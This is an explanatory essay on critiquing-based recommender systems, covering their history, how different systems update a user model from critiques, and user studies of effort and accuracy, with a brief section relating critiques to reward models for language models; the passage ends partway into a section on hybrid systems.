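# What critiquing-based recommender systems show about learning people's values from natural language critique

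## What a critique is and how critiquing recommenders work

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is likely to want from a collection too large to read through. Most recommenders work from behaviour, such as what the person has bought or rated and what similar people bought. A critiquing-based recommender works through a short conversation instead. It shows an option, the person says what should be different, and the system uses that reaction to choose what to show next. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1980s, for flats, restaurants, wines, cameras, computers and flights, and have tested many of them on volunteers. The results matter outside shopping because people now correct AI models in much the same way, by commenting on an answer in plain words. Developers would like to learn from those comments what people value.

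### One exchange

Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, illustrate their work with a tiny catalogue of student housing:

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no |
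| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no |

Suppose the system shows a student option 5, and the student answers "cheaper and closer". Options 1, 3 and 4 meet both conditions. The system shows option 3 because it is otherwise most like option 5, which is also an unfurnished apartment. The student can then accept it or give another critique.

The student's answer is a critique, a statement of what should be different about an option the system has shown. Each round of showing an option, reacting to it and updating is an interaction cycle. *Dynamic Critiquing* (Reilly, McCarthy and colleagues, 2004) divides the cycle into recommending, reviewing and revising. The person usually gives a rough request before the first cycle, and the cycles end when they pick something. Some systems carry forward only the current option and the latest critique.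 Others add each critique to a preference model, an explicit record of what the person wants and how much each part matters.

The loop exists because first requests are poor. People often don't know what the catalogue contains or what all of their own requirements are. *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems* (Pu and Chen, 2008) gives the example of a traveller who doesn't think to mention connecting airports until they see an itinerary with a change of planes somewhere they dislike.

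### Critiques and other ways of stating a preference

"Cheaper" only makes sense in comparison with something, such as a flat shown on the screen. It then specifies an attribute (price) and a direction (lower). Reilly and colleagues describe this as a directional preference, and count it as an advantage that the person never has to name a figure.

If the student had instead rated option 5 two stars out of five, the system could have inferred that the flat disappointed them, but not that the rent or distance was the problem. Ratings become useful in bulk, when a system can compare one person's pattern of ratings with many other people's, but a new user has to rate quite a few things before this works.

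A pairwise comparison does a little better. Say the student picks option 3 over option 5, and the two differ only in rent and distance. The student may care about rent, distance, or both, whereas the critique "cheaper and closer" shows that both matter. But well-chosen comparisons can reveal something the critique leaves out, the rate at which a person would trade one good for another. Decision analysts use a method called value function assessment, which asks questions such as whether a 30-square-metre home an hour from the centre is better than a 20-square-metre one five minutes away. With enough answers, an analyst can work out how much distance the person would accept for how much space. This requires a long questionnaire, which Viappiani and colleagues consider arduous, and they note that even professionals give inconsistent answers if they lack training.

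A person writing a query has to set conditions before seeing any options, so they must guess where the thresholds should lie. A student who searches the catalogue above for something under 600 francs and within 15 minutes gets no results, and can't tell from that which condition to relax.

A person can also give an instruction, such as "find me an unfurnished studio near the university", without looking at any option. An instruction can cover situations that have not come up yet, but only as far as the person has foreseen what will matter. Instructions and critiques are not always distinct in ordinary speech. "Make it cheaper" is phrased as an instruction, but it works as a critique when said about a particular flat.

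A critique contains a reference item as well as a requested change, and the reference item is easy to overlook. *On the Evolution of Critiquing Recommenders* (McGinty and Reilly, 2010) introduces the idea with a request for more like item A, but cheaper, where "like item A" conveys a lot about what the user wants. *The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999) describes an imaginary wine buyer who starts from a Pinot Noir he enjoyed, gets a similar bottle at $45, presses a button marked "Less $$" and arrives at one for $10 less. The catalogue held about 2,400 Pinot Noirs, many at the same price and rating. The buyer's liking for smooth, spicy wines with plenty of fruit entered the search through the first bottle, so he never had to put it into words.

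This assumes that silence means approval. The student who said nothing about furniture may prefer an unfurnished flat, may not care, or may not have noticed. A system that looks for the most similar flat treats all three cases the same way.

### From RABBIT to example critiquing

The idea goes back to *RABBIT* (Williams and Tou, 1982), which described a prototype database interface from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto for people with only a vague idea of what they want. Such people don't know which attributes the database records or what words it uses for them, such as whether a car is listed as red or crimson, and many find the syntax of formal queries hard. RABBIT displayed an example that matched the description so far, and the user corrected the description by pointing at parts of the example. The user could require an attribute or prohibit it, ask for alternatives to it, make it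 more specific, or open it up and describe it in turn. Williams and Tou considered letting users merely express displeasure and having the program guess the reason, but decided to have users state what was wrong. They reported no user tests and wrote that only real use could show whether the method was effective.

Robin Burke and others brought critiquing to shopping in the 1990s with their FindMe systems. *Knowledge-Based Navigation of Complex Information Spaces* (Burke, Hammond and Young, 1996) presented RentMe, which helped people find rental apartments in Chicago. A sister system, Entree, recommended restaurants on the web from the summer of 1996. Burke's group called a critique a "tweak". FindMe's users moved from one item to the next instead of editing a query as RABBIT's users did, which may be why Reilly and colleagues credit Burke's group with introducing critiquing, while other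 histories start with RABBIT.

The Automated Travel Assistant, which Linden, Hanks and Lesh built in 1997, kept an explicit preference model. Next to its best matches it showed extreme cases, such as the cheapest trip and the best nonstop one, to show travellers how far an attribute could improve. SmartClient, another travel system, followed in 2000. *Personalized navigation of heterogeneous product spaces using SmartClient* (Pu and Faltings, 2002) describes how it used constraint programming, in which software searches for solutions that meet stated conditions. SmartClient showed up to 30 itineraries at once, and travellers could see and revise the preference model at any time.

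Up to this point, most ready-made critiques were unit critiques, each about one attribute. FindMe had a few compound critiques, which change several attributes together. In a car recommender, "sportier" meant a bigger engine and faster acceleration, and allowed a higher price. But the designers chose these critiques in advance, and "sportier" is no use to someone who has narrowed the search to large family cars. Dynamic critiquing, which Reilly and colleagues introduced in 2004, generates new compound critiques in every cycle. The program compares each remaining computer with the one on the screen and records the differences as a pattern, such as slower processor, smaller monitor, higher price. It then finds combinations that recur across the patterns, using an algorithm that retailers use to find goods customers buy together. If half the remaining machines have a smaller screen and a larger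 disk than the current one, "smaller screen and larger disk" becomes a candidate for the menu of five critiques.

Compound critiques also address a fault in unit critiques that Chen and Pu point out in *Experiments on the Preference-Based Organization Interface in Recommender Systems* (2010). A menu of single attributes makes the attributes look independent. A shopper may press "cheaper" several times, reach a good price, and only then discover that the processor is now too slow, so the earlier steps were wasted.

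A menu still limits people to the critiques it lists. In the form of example critiquing that Pu and Chen's group developed in the mid-2000s, people compose their own critiques by choosing which attributes to improve and which to compromise on.

### Who composes the critique

Li Chen, who worked on several of these systems, sorts the field by how the critique gets made. Chen, in *Critiquing-based Recommender Systems and User Experiences*, distinguishes three main branches:

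- **Natural language.** The person talks or types. ExpertClerk, a sales assistant from 2001, showed three contrasting garments, explained that one cost twice as much because it was silk, and took replies such as that one was too dark compared with the others. The Adaptive Place Advisor of Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004) treated the choice of an item as a conversation in which the program asked about attributes and the person answered.
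- **System-suggested.** The person picks a critique from a list on the screen. FindMe's buttons belong here, and so does dynamic critiquing.
- **User-initiated.** The person builds the critique with some tool. In Apt Decision, flat-hunters dragged features of a sample apartment onto a scale with six positive and six negative slots. Example critiquing belongs here too.

Hybrid systems put a list of suggestions and a tool for composing critiques in the same interface.

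Natural language critiquing is by far the least studied branch. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (Jannach, Manzoor and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 121 papers and found that almost all critiquing systems relied only on forms, buttons and structured text. So most of what researchers have measured with shoppers involves critiques whose meaning a designer set in advance. This makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the meaning of a "cheaper" button is clear, but these critiques are less like the comments people type to a chatbot.

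### Measuring whether people find what they want

To judge whether a recommender worked well, an experimenter needs to know what the person wanted, and only that person can say. Viappiani and colleagues use a procedure from consumer research that they trace to Häubl and Trifts (2000). A participant chooses an option with the tool, then reviews every option in the catalogue without it and either keeps the first choice or switches. The option the participant judges best after the full review counts as the target option, and decision accuracy is the share of participants who had already chosen their target option with the tool. If 10 people out of 40 switch, accuracy is 75%. Experimenters weigh accuracy against effort, measured in interaction cycles or time.

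The procedure assumes that the choice someone makes after reviewing the full catalogue is what they truly prefer. That is reasonable if their preferences stay the same and the tool merely failed to show them a better flat. It is less reasonable if reading the catalogue changes what they want, and Viappiani and colleagues themselves hold that people construct their preferences while learning what is available. Some switches might then reflect a change of mind rather than a failure of the tool. Someone tired of looking at flats may also keep their first choice and be wrongly counted as a success. The method also needs a catalogue short enough for a volunteer to read.

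Simulations avoid these problems by fixing the shopper's preferences in advance. Reilly and colleagues removed one computer at a time from a catalogue of 120, treated it as the shopper's ideal, made the most similar remaining computer the target, and had a program pick critiques compatible with that target. This is a fair way to count cycles, but it can't show whether real shoppers' preferences stay the same.

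### Reward models and written critiques

Value learning means inferring what a system should aim for from what people say, choose or do. A critiquing recommender does a small part of this, for one person, one purchase and a list of attributes known beforehand. Developers of language models have usually relied on comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. From many such judgements the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r*(*A*). In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))), so equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developers then use reinforcement learning to change the language model so that its answers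 score higher. Two answers may differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, and, as with the student's choice between options 5 and 3, the mark does not record which difference decided it. A written critique can name that difference. The recommenders give a rough idea of how much more information a critique can convey. Each of the eight attributes of Reilly and colleagues' computers allows two unit critiques, one in each direction, which makes 16 in total. Picking one of 16 equally likely critiques conveys four bits of information, while picking one of two answers conveys at most one.

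Natural language feedback, meaning free-text comments on an output, is not limited to a fixed menu and could in principle convey far more than four bits. It can also steer a model, changing its behaviour in use through instructions, memory or stored preferences, without retraining it. But the formula above takes a choice between two answers as its input, so before a comment like "too formal, and the second paragraph misses my point" can train a reward model of this kind, someone or something has to work out what it implies about which answers are better.

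## How a critique changes the system's model of the user

When a student looking for a flat says "cheaper", the recommender has to change its records before it picks the next one. The simplest designs only shorten the list of candidates. Others adjust penalties, weights or a vector of learned numbers. Each method relies on a guess about what the student meant, so the same critique can lead to different flats.

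### Filtering on the latest critique

Viappiani and colleagues use their housing catalogue to show how a search can fail. They imagine a student who asks only for the lowest rent, though she would also like an unfurnished flat less than 10 minutes from the university. No flat meets all three preferences, so she will have to compromise. They assume that her target option, the compromise she would like best, is option 4, an unfurnished studio five minutes away at 600 francs.

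In a system without memory, each critique works as a filter. The program discards the flats that fail it and shows the remaining flat most like the current one. The student first sees option 1, the cheapest, and objects that it is furnished. The program shows option 3. She asks for something within 10 minutes and gets option 7. She objects that 800 francs is too much, and the program shows option 3 again because it is the most similar cheaper flat. She can go back and forth between options 3 and 7 indefinitely without seeing option 4.

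The cause is how the program measures similarity. Suppose it adds up the differences between two flats, counting a different type or different furnishing as 1, and scaling rent and distance so that the largest difference in the catalogue also counts as 1. Option 7 then differs from option 3 by 0.73 and option 4 by 1.3, mostly because option 4 is a studio and option 3 is an apartment. The student doesn't care about the type, but the program keeps recommending apartments because option 3 happened to be one.

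So this kind of filter treats a critique as a hard limit for only one cycle, and treats the user not mentioning an attribute as a request to keep it the same.

One fix is to remove every flat the student has already seen. If she then asks for "cheaper" after option 7, she gets option 5, an apartment 32 minutes away, and asking for "closer" gets her option 4. She wastes one cycle, and the system removes flats she might later want back.

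### Adding up penalties

Viappiani and colleagues prefer to store every critique as a soft constraint, a function that gives an option a penalty according to how badly it violates a preference. Their example is someone who wants at least 30 square metres but could live with up to 5 less. For a floor area of *x* square metres, the penalty is:

- 1 if *x* < 25
- 0.2 × (30 − *x*) if 25 ≤ *x* ≤ 30
- 0 if *x* > 30

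A flat of 28 square metres gets a penalty of 0.4. The same person can add a second constraint, such as no more than 50 square metres, with a penalty that climbs from 0 at 50 to 1 at 55. The system adds up each option's penalties and recommends the option with the lowest total.

To apply this to the student, suppose the rent penalty rises evenly from 0 at 400 francs to 1 at 800. A furnished flat gets a penalty of 1, and each minute beyond 10 adds 0.2, up to a maximum of 1. The totals after each of her requests are:

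| Option | "Cheap" | plus "unfurnished" | plus "within 10 minutes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: room, 400 francs, 17 min, furnished | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2: room, 500 francs, 32 min, furnished | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3: apartment, 600 francs, 14 min, unfurnished | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4: studio, 600 francs, 5 min, unfurnished | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5: apartment, 650 francs, 32 min, unfurnished | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.625 |
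| 6: studio, 700 francs, 2 min, furnished | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 7: apartment, 800 francs, 7 min, unfurnished | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the first request, option 1 ranks first. After the second, options 3 and 4 tie (in the original example the program shows option 3), and after the third, option 4 is clearly ahead. Option 4 still costs 200 francs more than the cheapest flat. If the program had applied all three requests as hard filters, it would have found no flats.

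A system can also judge each flat by its largest single penalty instead of summing the penalties. But then two flats with the same worst fault get the same score, even if one of them is better in every other respect.

With a soft constraint, the system treats a critique as a wish that the person can trade against other wishes, and keeps it until the person removes it. The system now assumes the student is indifferent to any attribute they haven't mentioned, so the difference between a studio and an apartment no longer affects how it compares flats.

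The slopes are a weak point because few people could say exactly where their tolerance ends. Designers pick numbers that suit most users and show several of the top options to compensate for the error. Viappiani and colleagues report, from their group's earlier analysis, that the chance of the person's real favourite being among the options shown depends on the number of preferences and the size of the errors, but not on the size of the catalogue. The chance drops quickly as preferences are added, so a long series of critiques gives the system more information but also more opportunities for error.

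Storing critiques also preserves mistakes about what the person wants. Suppose the system had begun by asking the student to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment. She has no preference among them, but she might answer "apartment" because apartments usually come unfurnished. Decision analysts call this kind of stand-in a means objective. If "apartment" replaces "unfurnished" in the sums above, the total for option 4 rises to 1.5 and option 7 wins with 1. A system with a preference model keeps this mistake, which a system without memory would have dropped after one cycle.

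### Changing the weights

The penalties above give each wish the same maximum, but people care about some attributes more than others. Multi-attribute utility theory, a standard tool of decision analysis, handles this with weights. In its simplest form, the utility of an option with attribute values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is:

*U* = *w*₁*V*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*V*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*V*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *V* turns an attribute's value into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. The designer can fix the scoring functions in advance and have the system learn the weights from critiques.

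Zhang and Pu (2006), in *A Comparative Study of Compound Critique Generation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, start by giving each of the *n* attributes a weight of 1/*n*. Their program finds the five products with the highest utility, describes how each differs from the product on the screen, and offers these descriptions as compound critiques. When the person picks one, the program compares each attribute of the product it describes with the value on record. It doubles the attribute's weight if the new value is at least as good and halves it if the new value is worse.

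A different student is looking at option 6 and picks "cheaper, but further away", which leads to option 1. Type has no natural better or worse, so this example leaves it out and gives rent, distance and furnishing starting weights of 1/3 each. Rent has improved, so its weight doubles to 2/3. Distance has got worse, so its weight halves to 1/6. Both flats are furnished, which counts as "at least as good", so the weight of furnishing also doubles to 2/3. Rent and furnishing now each carry 44% of the total weight and distance carries 11%, although the student never mentioned furnishing.

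The later system of Chen and Pu avoids this. It changes only the weights of the attributes that the chosen critique names, adding 0.25 for each improved attribute and subtracting 0.25 for each compromised one. For the same student, rent rises to 0.58, distance falls to 0.08, and furnishing stays at 0.33. But when the system composes its suggestions, it does assume which direction is better for attributes the person hasn't mentioned, for example that a faster processor is better than a slower one.

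Both systems treat a critique as a preference that can be outweighed but has a lasting effect. When a user accepts an option that is worse on some attribute, both systems infer that the attribute matters little to the user. This inference is unreliable because the student may care a lot about distance and have picked option 1 only because none of the options shown was both cheap and close.

The formula also assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. A student who owns a bed and a desk might want an unfurnished apartment but not mind a furnished room, and no single weight for furnishing can express that. Zhang and Pu acknowledge that their model can make errors when attributes interact.

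### Keeping a history

Incremental critiquing, a successor to dynamic critiquing, keeps the filter and also stores the user's past critiques. Contreras and Salamó set out the full algorithm in *Data-driven decision making in Critique-based Recommenders*. If a person looking at a $300 camera asks for a cheaper one, the program records the critique as "price below $300". It thus turns a comparison with one camera into a fixed threshold that it applies to every camera from then on.

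To choose the next item, the program first discards everything that fails the latest critique. It then ranks the rest by:

quality = 0.75 × compatibility + 0.25 × similarity

Compatibility is the share of the stored critiques that an item satisfies, and similarity compares the item with the one on the screen.

This solves the first student's problem at option 7, where the plain filter sent her back to option 3. By now she has asked for something unfurnished, within 10 minutes, and cheaper than 800 francs. Option 4 satisfies all three critiques (compatibility 1), and option 3 satisfies two (compatibility 0.67). Option 3 is more similar to option 7 (0.82 against 0.61, taking similarity as 1 minus the average difference over the four attributes), but similarity counts for only a quarter of the score, so option 4 scores 0.90 and option 3 scores 0.70. The full algorithm also removes items it has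 already shown, but option 4 would win even if option 3 were not removed.

The system thus treats the latest critique as a hard limit and older ones as soft preferences with equal weight. When the user doesn't critique an attribute, the system still favours keeping it as it is, though less strongly than before. Equal weights are hard to defend if people learn about the catalogue as they go, since they knew least when they made their first critiques. Contreras and Salamó therefore also test a version that gives recent critiques more weight.

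### Moving a learned vector

All of these methods need a catalogue that lists the attributes. Catalogues don't record how citrusy a beer tastes, but reviewers often mention it. In *Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Luo, Sanner and colleagues built a system that takes critiques of such qualities.

The system represents each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from which users liked which items. To predict how much someone will like a beer, it multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It also collects common phrases from reviews, such as "citrus" and "roasted", and learns a linear formula that predicts a user's vector from how often they wrote each phrase. A critique here means a dislike of one phrase attached to the recommended item. Because the formula converts phrases into the same kind of vector that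 represents users, a critique can shift the user's vector and change the ranking of everything in the catalogue.

*Self-Supervised Bot Play for Conversational Recommendation with Justifications* (Li, Majumder and McAuley, 2021) describes a variant that is easy to work through by hand. In one version of the system, the user's vector is the sum of a learned part and a part computed from the user's phrase counts. The counts start from the user's past reviews. When the user critiques a phrase, the system subtracts from that phrase's count the number of times the user has written it, or 1 if they never have.

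Suppose a drinker has a learned vector of (0.5, 0.5), and has written "citrus" three times and "roasted" once. Each "citrus" adds (0.3, 0) and each "roasted" adds (0, 0.3), which makes the full vector (1.4, 0.8). All the numbers here are invented. The scores of three beers before and after the drinker critiques "citrus" would be:

| Beer | Vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrusy | (1, 0.2) | 1.56 | 0.66 |
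| Cherry | (0.9, 0.3) | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Roasted | (0.3, 1) | 1.22 | 0.95 |

The critique lowers the "citrus" count from 3 to 0 and changes the vector to (0.5, 0.8), so the roasted beer moves from last place to first. The cherry beer falls almost as far as the citrusy one, though the drinker never complained about cherry. The two beers have similar vectors because, in this invented data, the same people tend to like both. The program relies on correlations in other people's tastes when the drinker hasn't mentioned a flavor.

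The starting point of the counts matters too. The drinker's "citrus" count ends at 0, which is neutral, while a complaint about a phrase they had never written would take that phrase's count to −1. Luo and colleagues keep critiques in a separate record that starts at zero, so the same complaint about citrus would count as −3 there. In that record, the more often someone has mentioned citrus, the more strongly their complaint about it counts.

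In both versions, a critique shifts the recommendations without ruling any item out, and its effect lasts. Luo and colleagues chose not to remove every beer whose reviews contain the critiqued phrase because review text is unreliable. A beer may taste of citrus even if no reviewer wrote the word.

When a user gives several critiques, the system also has to decide how much each one should count. A plain average treats them as equal and independent, but Luo and colleagues point out that they are often neither, since a later critique may refine an earlier one and two critiques may overlap. *A Ranking Optimization Approach to Latent Linear Critiquing for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Li, Sanner and colleagues, 2020) identifies a more basic problem, which is that averaging doesn't guarantee that beers described as citrusy will drop in the ranking after someone complains about citrus.

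Luo and colleagues choose the critique weights that maximize the score gap between items without the critiqued phrase and items with it. Each weight can range from −1 to 1, so that overlapping critiques can partly cancel each other. In simulations with beer reviews, this method put the target beer at the top of the list within 10 cycles in 14.9% of sessions, compared with 12% for plain averaging. When they widened the range to ±100, the figure fell to 8.5%.

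The 2020 follow-up explains that such a method is fragile because maximising a gap pushes the weights to the ends of the range the designer allows. Its replacement requires only that items with the phrase lose points and items without it gain some, and otherwise keeps the weights close to the average. In one simulation with Yelp restaurant reviews, the new method brought the target into the top 20 in 13.4% of sessions, against 7.6% for the gap method and 8.6% for averaging. The target still missed the top 20 in most sessions, even though the simulated diners were programmed to pick the most telling phrase each time.

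### Conflicts and second thoughts

*A Comparison of Two Compound Critiquing Systems* (Reilly, Zhang and colleagues, 2007), a later collaboration between the groups behind incremental critiquing and the utility model, notes that users are not always consistent and that the model of their preferences has to resolve the conflicts. The update rule determines how it does this.

In the algorithm that Contreras and Salamó describe, the newest critique takes precedence. If the record contains "price below $300" and the person later asks for something above $400, the program deletes the older critique. If they ask for something below $200 instead, the program replaces the old threshold with the new one. This works well for someone who has changed their mind, but less well for someone who only wants to relax a limit. If a shopper has pressed "cheaper" too often and now asks for something more expensive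 to get a better lens, the program records a preference for high prices, and cameras below the new threshold lose points.

Soft constraints make retraction cleaner, because the person can delete one preference without changing the rest. Viappiani and colleagues require this of any preference model. But the person has to work out which stored preference is causing the problem.

When the system models the user with weights, the effect of going back depends on the rule for updating them. Suppose the student who moved from option 6 to option 1 regrets it and picks a critique that leads to another flat just like option 6. Under Zhang and Pu's rule, the weights of rent and distance return to 1/3, but the weight of furnishing doubles a second time, to 4/3. Furnishing now carries two thirds of the total weight, though she still hasn't mentioned it. Chen and Pu's rule returns all three weights to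 1/3. That seems more sensible, but it discards what she has revealed, that saving 300 francs was not worth 15 extra minutes to her.

The latent systems described above don't let users take back a critique. Their formulas only subtract, so a drinker who rejected citrus can't later tell the program that citrus is fine.

People may want to return to an earlier item as well as to an earlier preference. Zhang and Pu's program deletes all five suggested products after each choice, including the four that the person passed over. McSherry and Aha's *The Ins and Outs of Critiquing* describes the worst case, in which someone rules out all the cheaper alternatives and then finds that the one product they would still accept is gone. But if the program keeps every product, some suitable ones may be impossible to reach by any sequence of critiques, as option 4 was in the loop. McSherry and Aha designed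 a method that allows repeat recommendations and deals with the unreachable products. It worked best when users did not critique attributes they already found acceptable.

Another approach treats conflicting critiques as noise. If one player calls a video game too slow at speed 5 and another calls it too fast at speed 4, no speed satisfies both as hard limits. Medlar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences*, read "too slow" as evidence that the best speed is higher than the current one by an unknown amount. They collect such critiques from many people at randomly chosen settings and fit a statistical model that allows for error, so opposing critiques shift the estimate in opposite directions instead of ruling out every speed.

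They first tried the method on a jar of 568 jelly beans. Each of 60 people at a conference said whether the jar held more or fewer beans than a random number between 0 and 1,000. The method's estimate from these answers was 455. The same people's direct guesses averaged 466, so the one-word answers captured the group's opinion about as well as asking for a number did. Both estimates were more than 100 beans too low. Forty-seven of the participants said the comparison took less mental effort than the guess.

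## How much effort critiquing takes and what it buys

Each critique requires a person to read what is on the screen, work out what is wrong with it, and express this through the system's buttons or forms. Designers have mostly tried to reduce this effort, often successfully. It is less clear how much of the reduction comes from the critiques themselves, and whether people who put in less effort still find the option they want.

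### Four measures of effort

The most common measure of effort is the number of interaction cycles, because log files record it exactly and simulated shoppers can produce it. But some cycles take more effort than others. A student who presses "cheaper" six times completes six cycles in perhaps half a minute. Another student compares seven flats, decides she would accept a longer walk for a lower rent, and fills in a form to tell the system. She completes only one cycle, but it may take her longer than the first student's six.

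Measuring effort by time includes the reading and thinking that a cycle count leaves out, but it also includes interruptions and the minutes people spend looking at a flat for enjoyment.

Counting the pages a person visits gives a rough idea of where the effort goes. Chen (2008), in *User Decision Improvement and Trust Building in Product Recommender Systems*, breaks an online shopper's work into steps such as browsing alternatives, setting filters, opening product details and putting products aside to compare. If a tool halves the number of critiques but its recommendations are hard to judge at a glance, people may still open more detail pages.

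Researchers measure felt effort with questionnaires. Chen asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I easily found the information I was looking for". Their answers may not match the time they spent, since ten minutes of interesting comparison can feel easier than five minutes of hunting for a missing button. Felt effort may well matter most to a shop. *Evaluating product search and recommender systems* describes the practical worry that people will turn away from a tool that requires too much effort.

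All four measures can fall because people give up. Someone who settles for the least objectionable flat after two cycles finishes quickly and may even report that the session was easy. So lower effort means little without decision accuracy, the share of people who still prefer their choice after reviewing the whole catalogue.

### Fewer cycles with compound critiques

Compound critiques, which combine several attributes, should shorten sessions because each one can rule out more products than a unit critique. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 computers. If each unit critique rules out half of those that remain, it takes seven critiques to get down to one computer. If only a fifth of the remaining computers satisfy each compound critique, it takes three. This is why the dynamic critiquing program gives priority to combinations that fewer products satisfy. However, a narrow critique is also less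 likely to be what the person wants.

In simulations by Reilly and colleagues, compound critiques cut the number of cycles by up to 40%. The simulated shopper knew its target and never overlooked a suggestion that led towards it. Real shoppers are less diligent, so McCarthy, McGinty and colleagues (2005) tested the main versions of the technique in a large trial with real users, reported in *On the Evaluation of Dynamic Critiquing*.

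In the best-known result from this group's live trials, as Chen and Pu report it, users averaged 29 cycles when they applied unit critiques and 6 when they actively selected the compound critiques offered. That 79% reduction is about twice the largest one in the simulations.

Some of the gap probably arises because users "actively selected" compound critiques rather than being assigned to use them. A dynamic critiquing screen offers unit and compound critiques together, and people choose which to press. A shopper whose wishes happen to match the suggested compound critiques will use more of them and also finish sooner, while one with unusual wishes has to fall back on unit critiques and search for longer. Sessions with many compound critiques could therefore be shorter even if the suggestions did little to shorten any individual shopper's search. A fairer test would randomly assign shoppers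 to see the suggestions or not, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who ignored the suggestions.

Chen and Pu also cite a user evaluation in which incremental critiquing, the version that stores past critiques, reduced cycles by up to a further 34%. This result is easier to interpret because it compares two versions of the system instead of two ways of using it, but 34% is the best case.

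Neither figure includes the effort of reading the menu. Zhang, Jones and Pu (2008), in *A Visual Interface for Critiquing-based Recommender Systems*, started from the observation that people often found compound critiques too complex and admitted they hadn't read all of the information. A critique such as "more memory, more disk space, but less battery" takes a moment to understand, and the screen shows several in every cycle.

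Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentences with rows of icons, one for each attribute. An arrow shows whether the value goes up or down, and the colour shows whether the change is good (green), bad (red) or absent (grey). Each volunteer used both interfaces, one for laptops and the other for digital cameras, in varied order. People applied compound critiques more often with the icons, and the icons substantially reduced their interaction effort when the products were complex. Both interfaces generated critiques the same way, so the presentation alone made the difference.

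Zhang and colleagues point out that the icons also let a user choose a critique quickly by counting the good and bad ones, and they regard this as support for the decision. But counting gives every attribute the same importance, so a laptop with four slight improvements and a battery that lasts an hour would look like a good choice. The system then records the choice as evidence of what the user wants, although the user may have made it by counting icons.

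### Composing critiques or picking them

People who compose their own critiques do more work in each cycle than people who pick from a menu. Chen describes an early test of whether this is worth the extra effort. Pu and Kumar had 22 people perform set tasks with both example critiquing and an ordinary ranked list, sortable by attributes such as price or size, with half starting on each tool. On simple tasks, people took about as long and made about as many errors with either tool, even though they knew the ranked list much better. On tasks with more complex trade-offs, they were 15% faster with example critiquing and made 75% fewer errors. The experimenters had set the correct answers, so the result shows that the tool helps people carry out a trade-off they have been told to make, but not that it helps them find what they themselves want.

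A ranked list is also a fairly weak baseline. In *Evaluating Critiquing-Based Recommender Agents*, Chen and Pu (2006) compared example critiquing with dynamic critiquing in a study of 36 participants. With example critiquing, 86% of people found their target option, compared with 47% for dynamic critiquing, and they needed an average of 2.1 cycles rather than 7.6. Participants also reported less effort, more confidence in their choice, and stronger intentions to buy the product and return to the tool when they used example critiquing.

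People took about the same amount of time with both methods, though, so each of the 2.1 cycles with example critiquing lasted about three and a half times as long as each of the 7.6 cycles with the other method. Counting only cycles would therefore overstate the effort that example critiquing saved, because it cut the number of cycles by nearly three quarters but hardly changed the total time. Its advantage was that people made better choices in the same amount of time.

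People may have chosen better with example critiquing because they saw more of the catalogue, rather than because they could compose their own critiques. Example critiquing showed seven products on a screen and dynamic critiquing showed one, so a person could see 14 products on two screens of the first but only eight on eight screens of the second.

Chen's thesis includes a follow-up that separates the two explanations. Chen modified both tools so that they showed equally many items and differed only in how people made their critiques. The first screen now showed one item in both. With 36 new participants, the difference in accuracy vanished:

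| Share of people who found their target option | Example critiquing | Dynamic critiquing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: seven items on a screen against one | 86% | 47% |
| Follow-up: equally many items, one on the first screen | 47% | 53% |

The result for dynamic critiquing barely changed between the experiments, while the result for example critiquing fell by 39 points, too much to attribute to chance in groups of this size. People could still compose whatever critiques they liked, so that freedom alone can't have produced the 86%. The most likely cause of the fall is the change to the first screen. People in the first experiment needed only about two cycles on average, so many of them must have chosen from products they saw very early, and the opening screen was a large part of their session. Seeing seven products also gives people a rough idea of what the catalogue contains and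 which compromises they will have to make, which seeing a single product can't do.

This explanation rests on a comparison between two experiments with different volunteers. A cleaner design would have kept example critiquing fixed and randomly assigned people to a first screen with one item or seven. The 86% is not evidence that people reveal their preferences better when they compose critiques themselves, but the follow-up doesn't show that composing them is useless. Chen still regards user control as a strength of example critiquing, and control may matter for reasons other than accuracy.

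Another trial had the same weakness. In Reilly, Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating Compound Critiquing Recommenders* (2007), 83 people looked for a laptop in a catalogue of 400 using two systems, one based on dynamic critiquing and the other on Zhang and Pu's utility model. The utility-based system did slightly better on efficiency and satisfaction. However, each system kept the interface from its own earlier studies. The dynamic critiques appeared as a single line of text, while the utility-based ones listed improvements and compromises separately and let people look at the product behind each suggestion. The researchers came to believe the interface had influenced people more than the critiques had.

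People had also searched the same laptops twice, so they knew the catalogue better when they used the second system. For a second trial, Reilly and colleagues gave both systems the detailed interface and added a catalogue of 103 cameras, so that nobody had to search the same products again. They divided people among four conditions, with roughly 20 in each, to balance the order of the systems and of the catalogues. Without these controls, a difference in results could have come from the interface or from familiarity with the products rather than from how each system filled its menu.

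### Hybrids and better suggestions

Suggested critiques take little effort when one of them fits, but when none does, the person needs another way to say what is wrong. Chen therefore built two hybrid systems that offer both.

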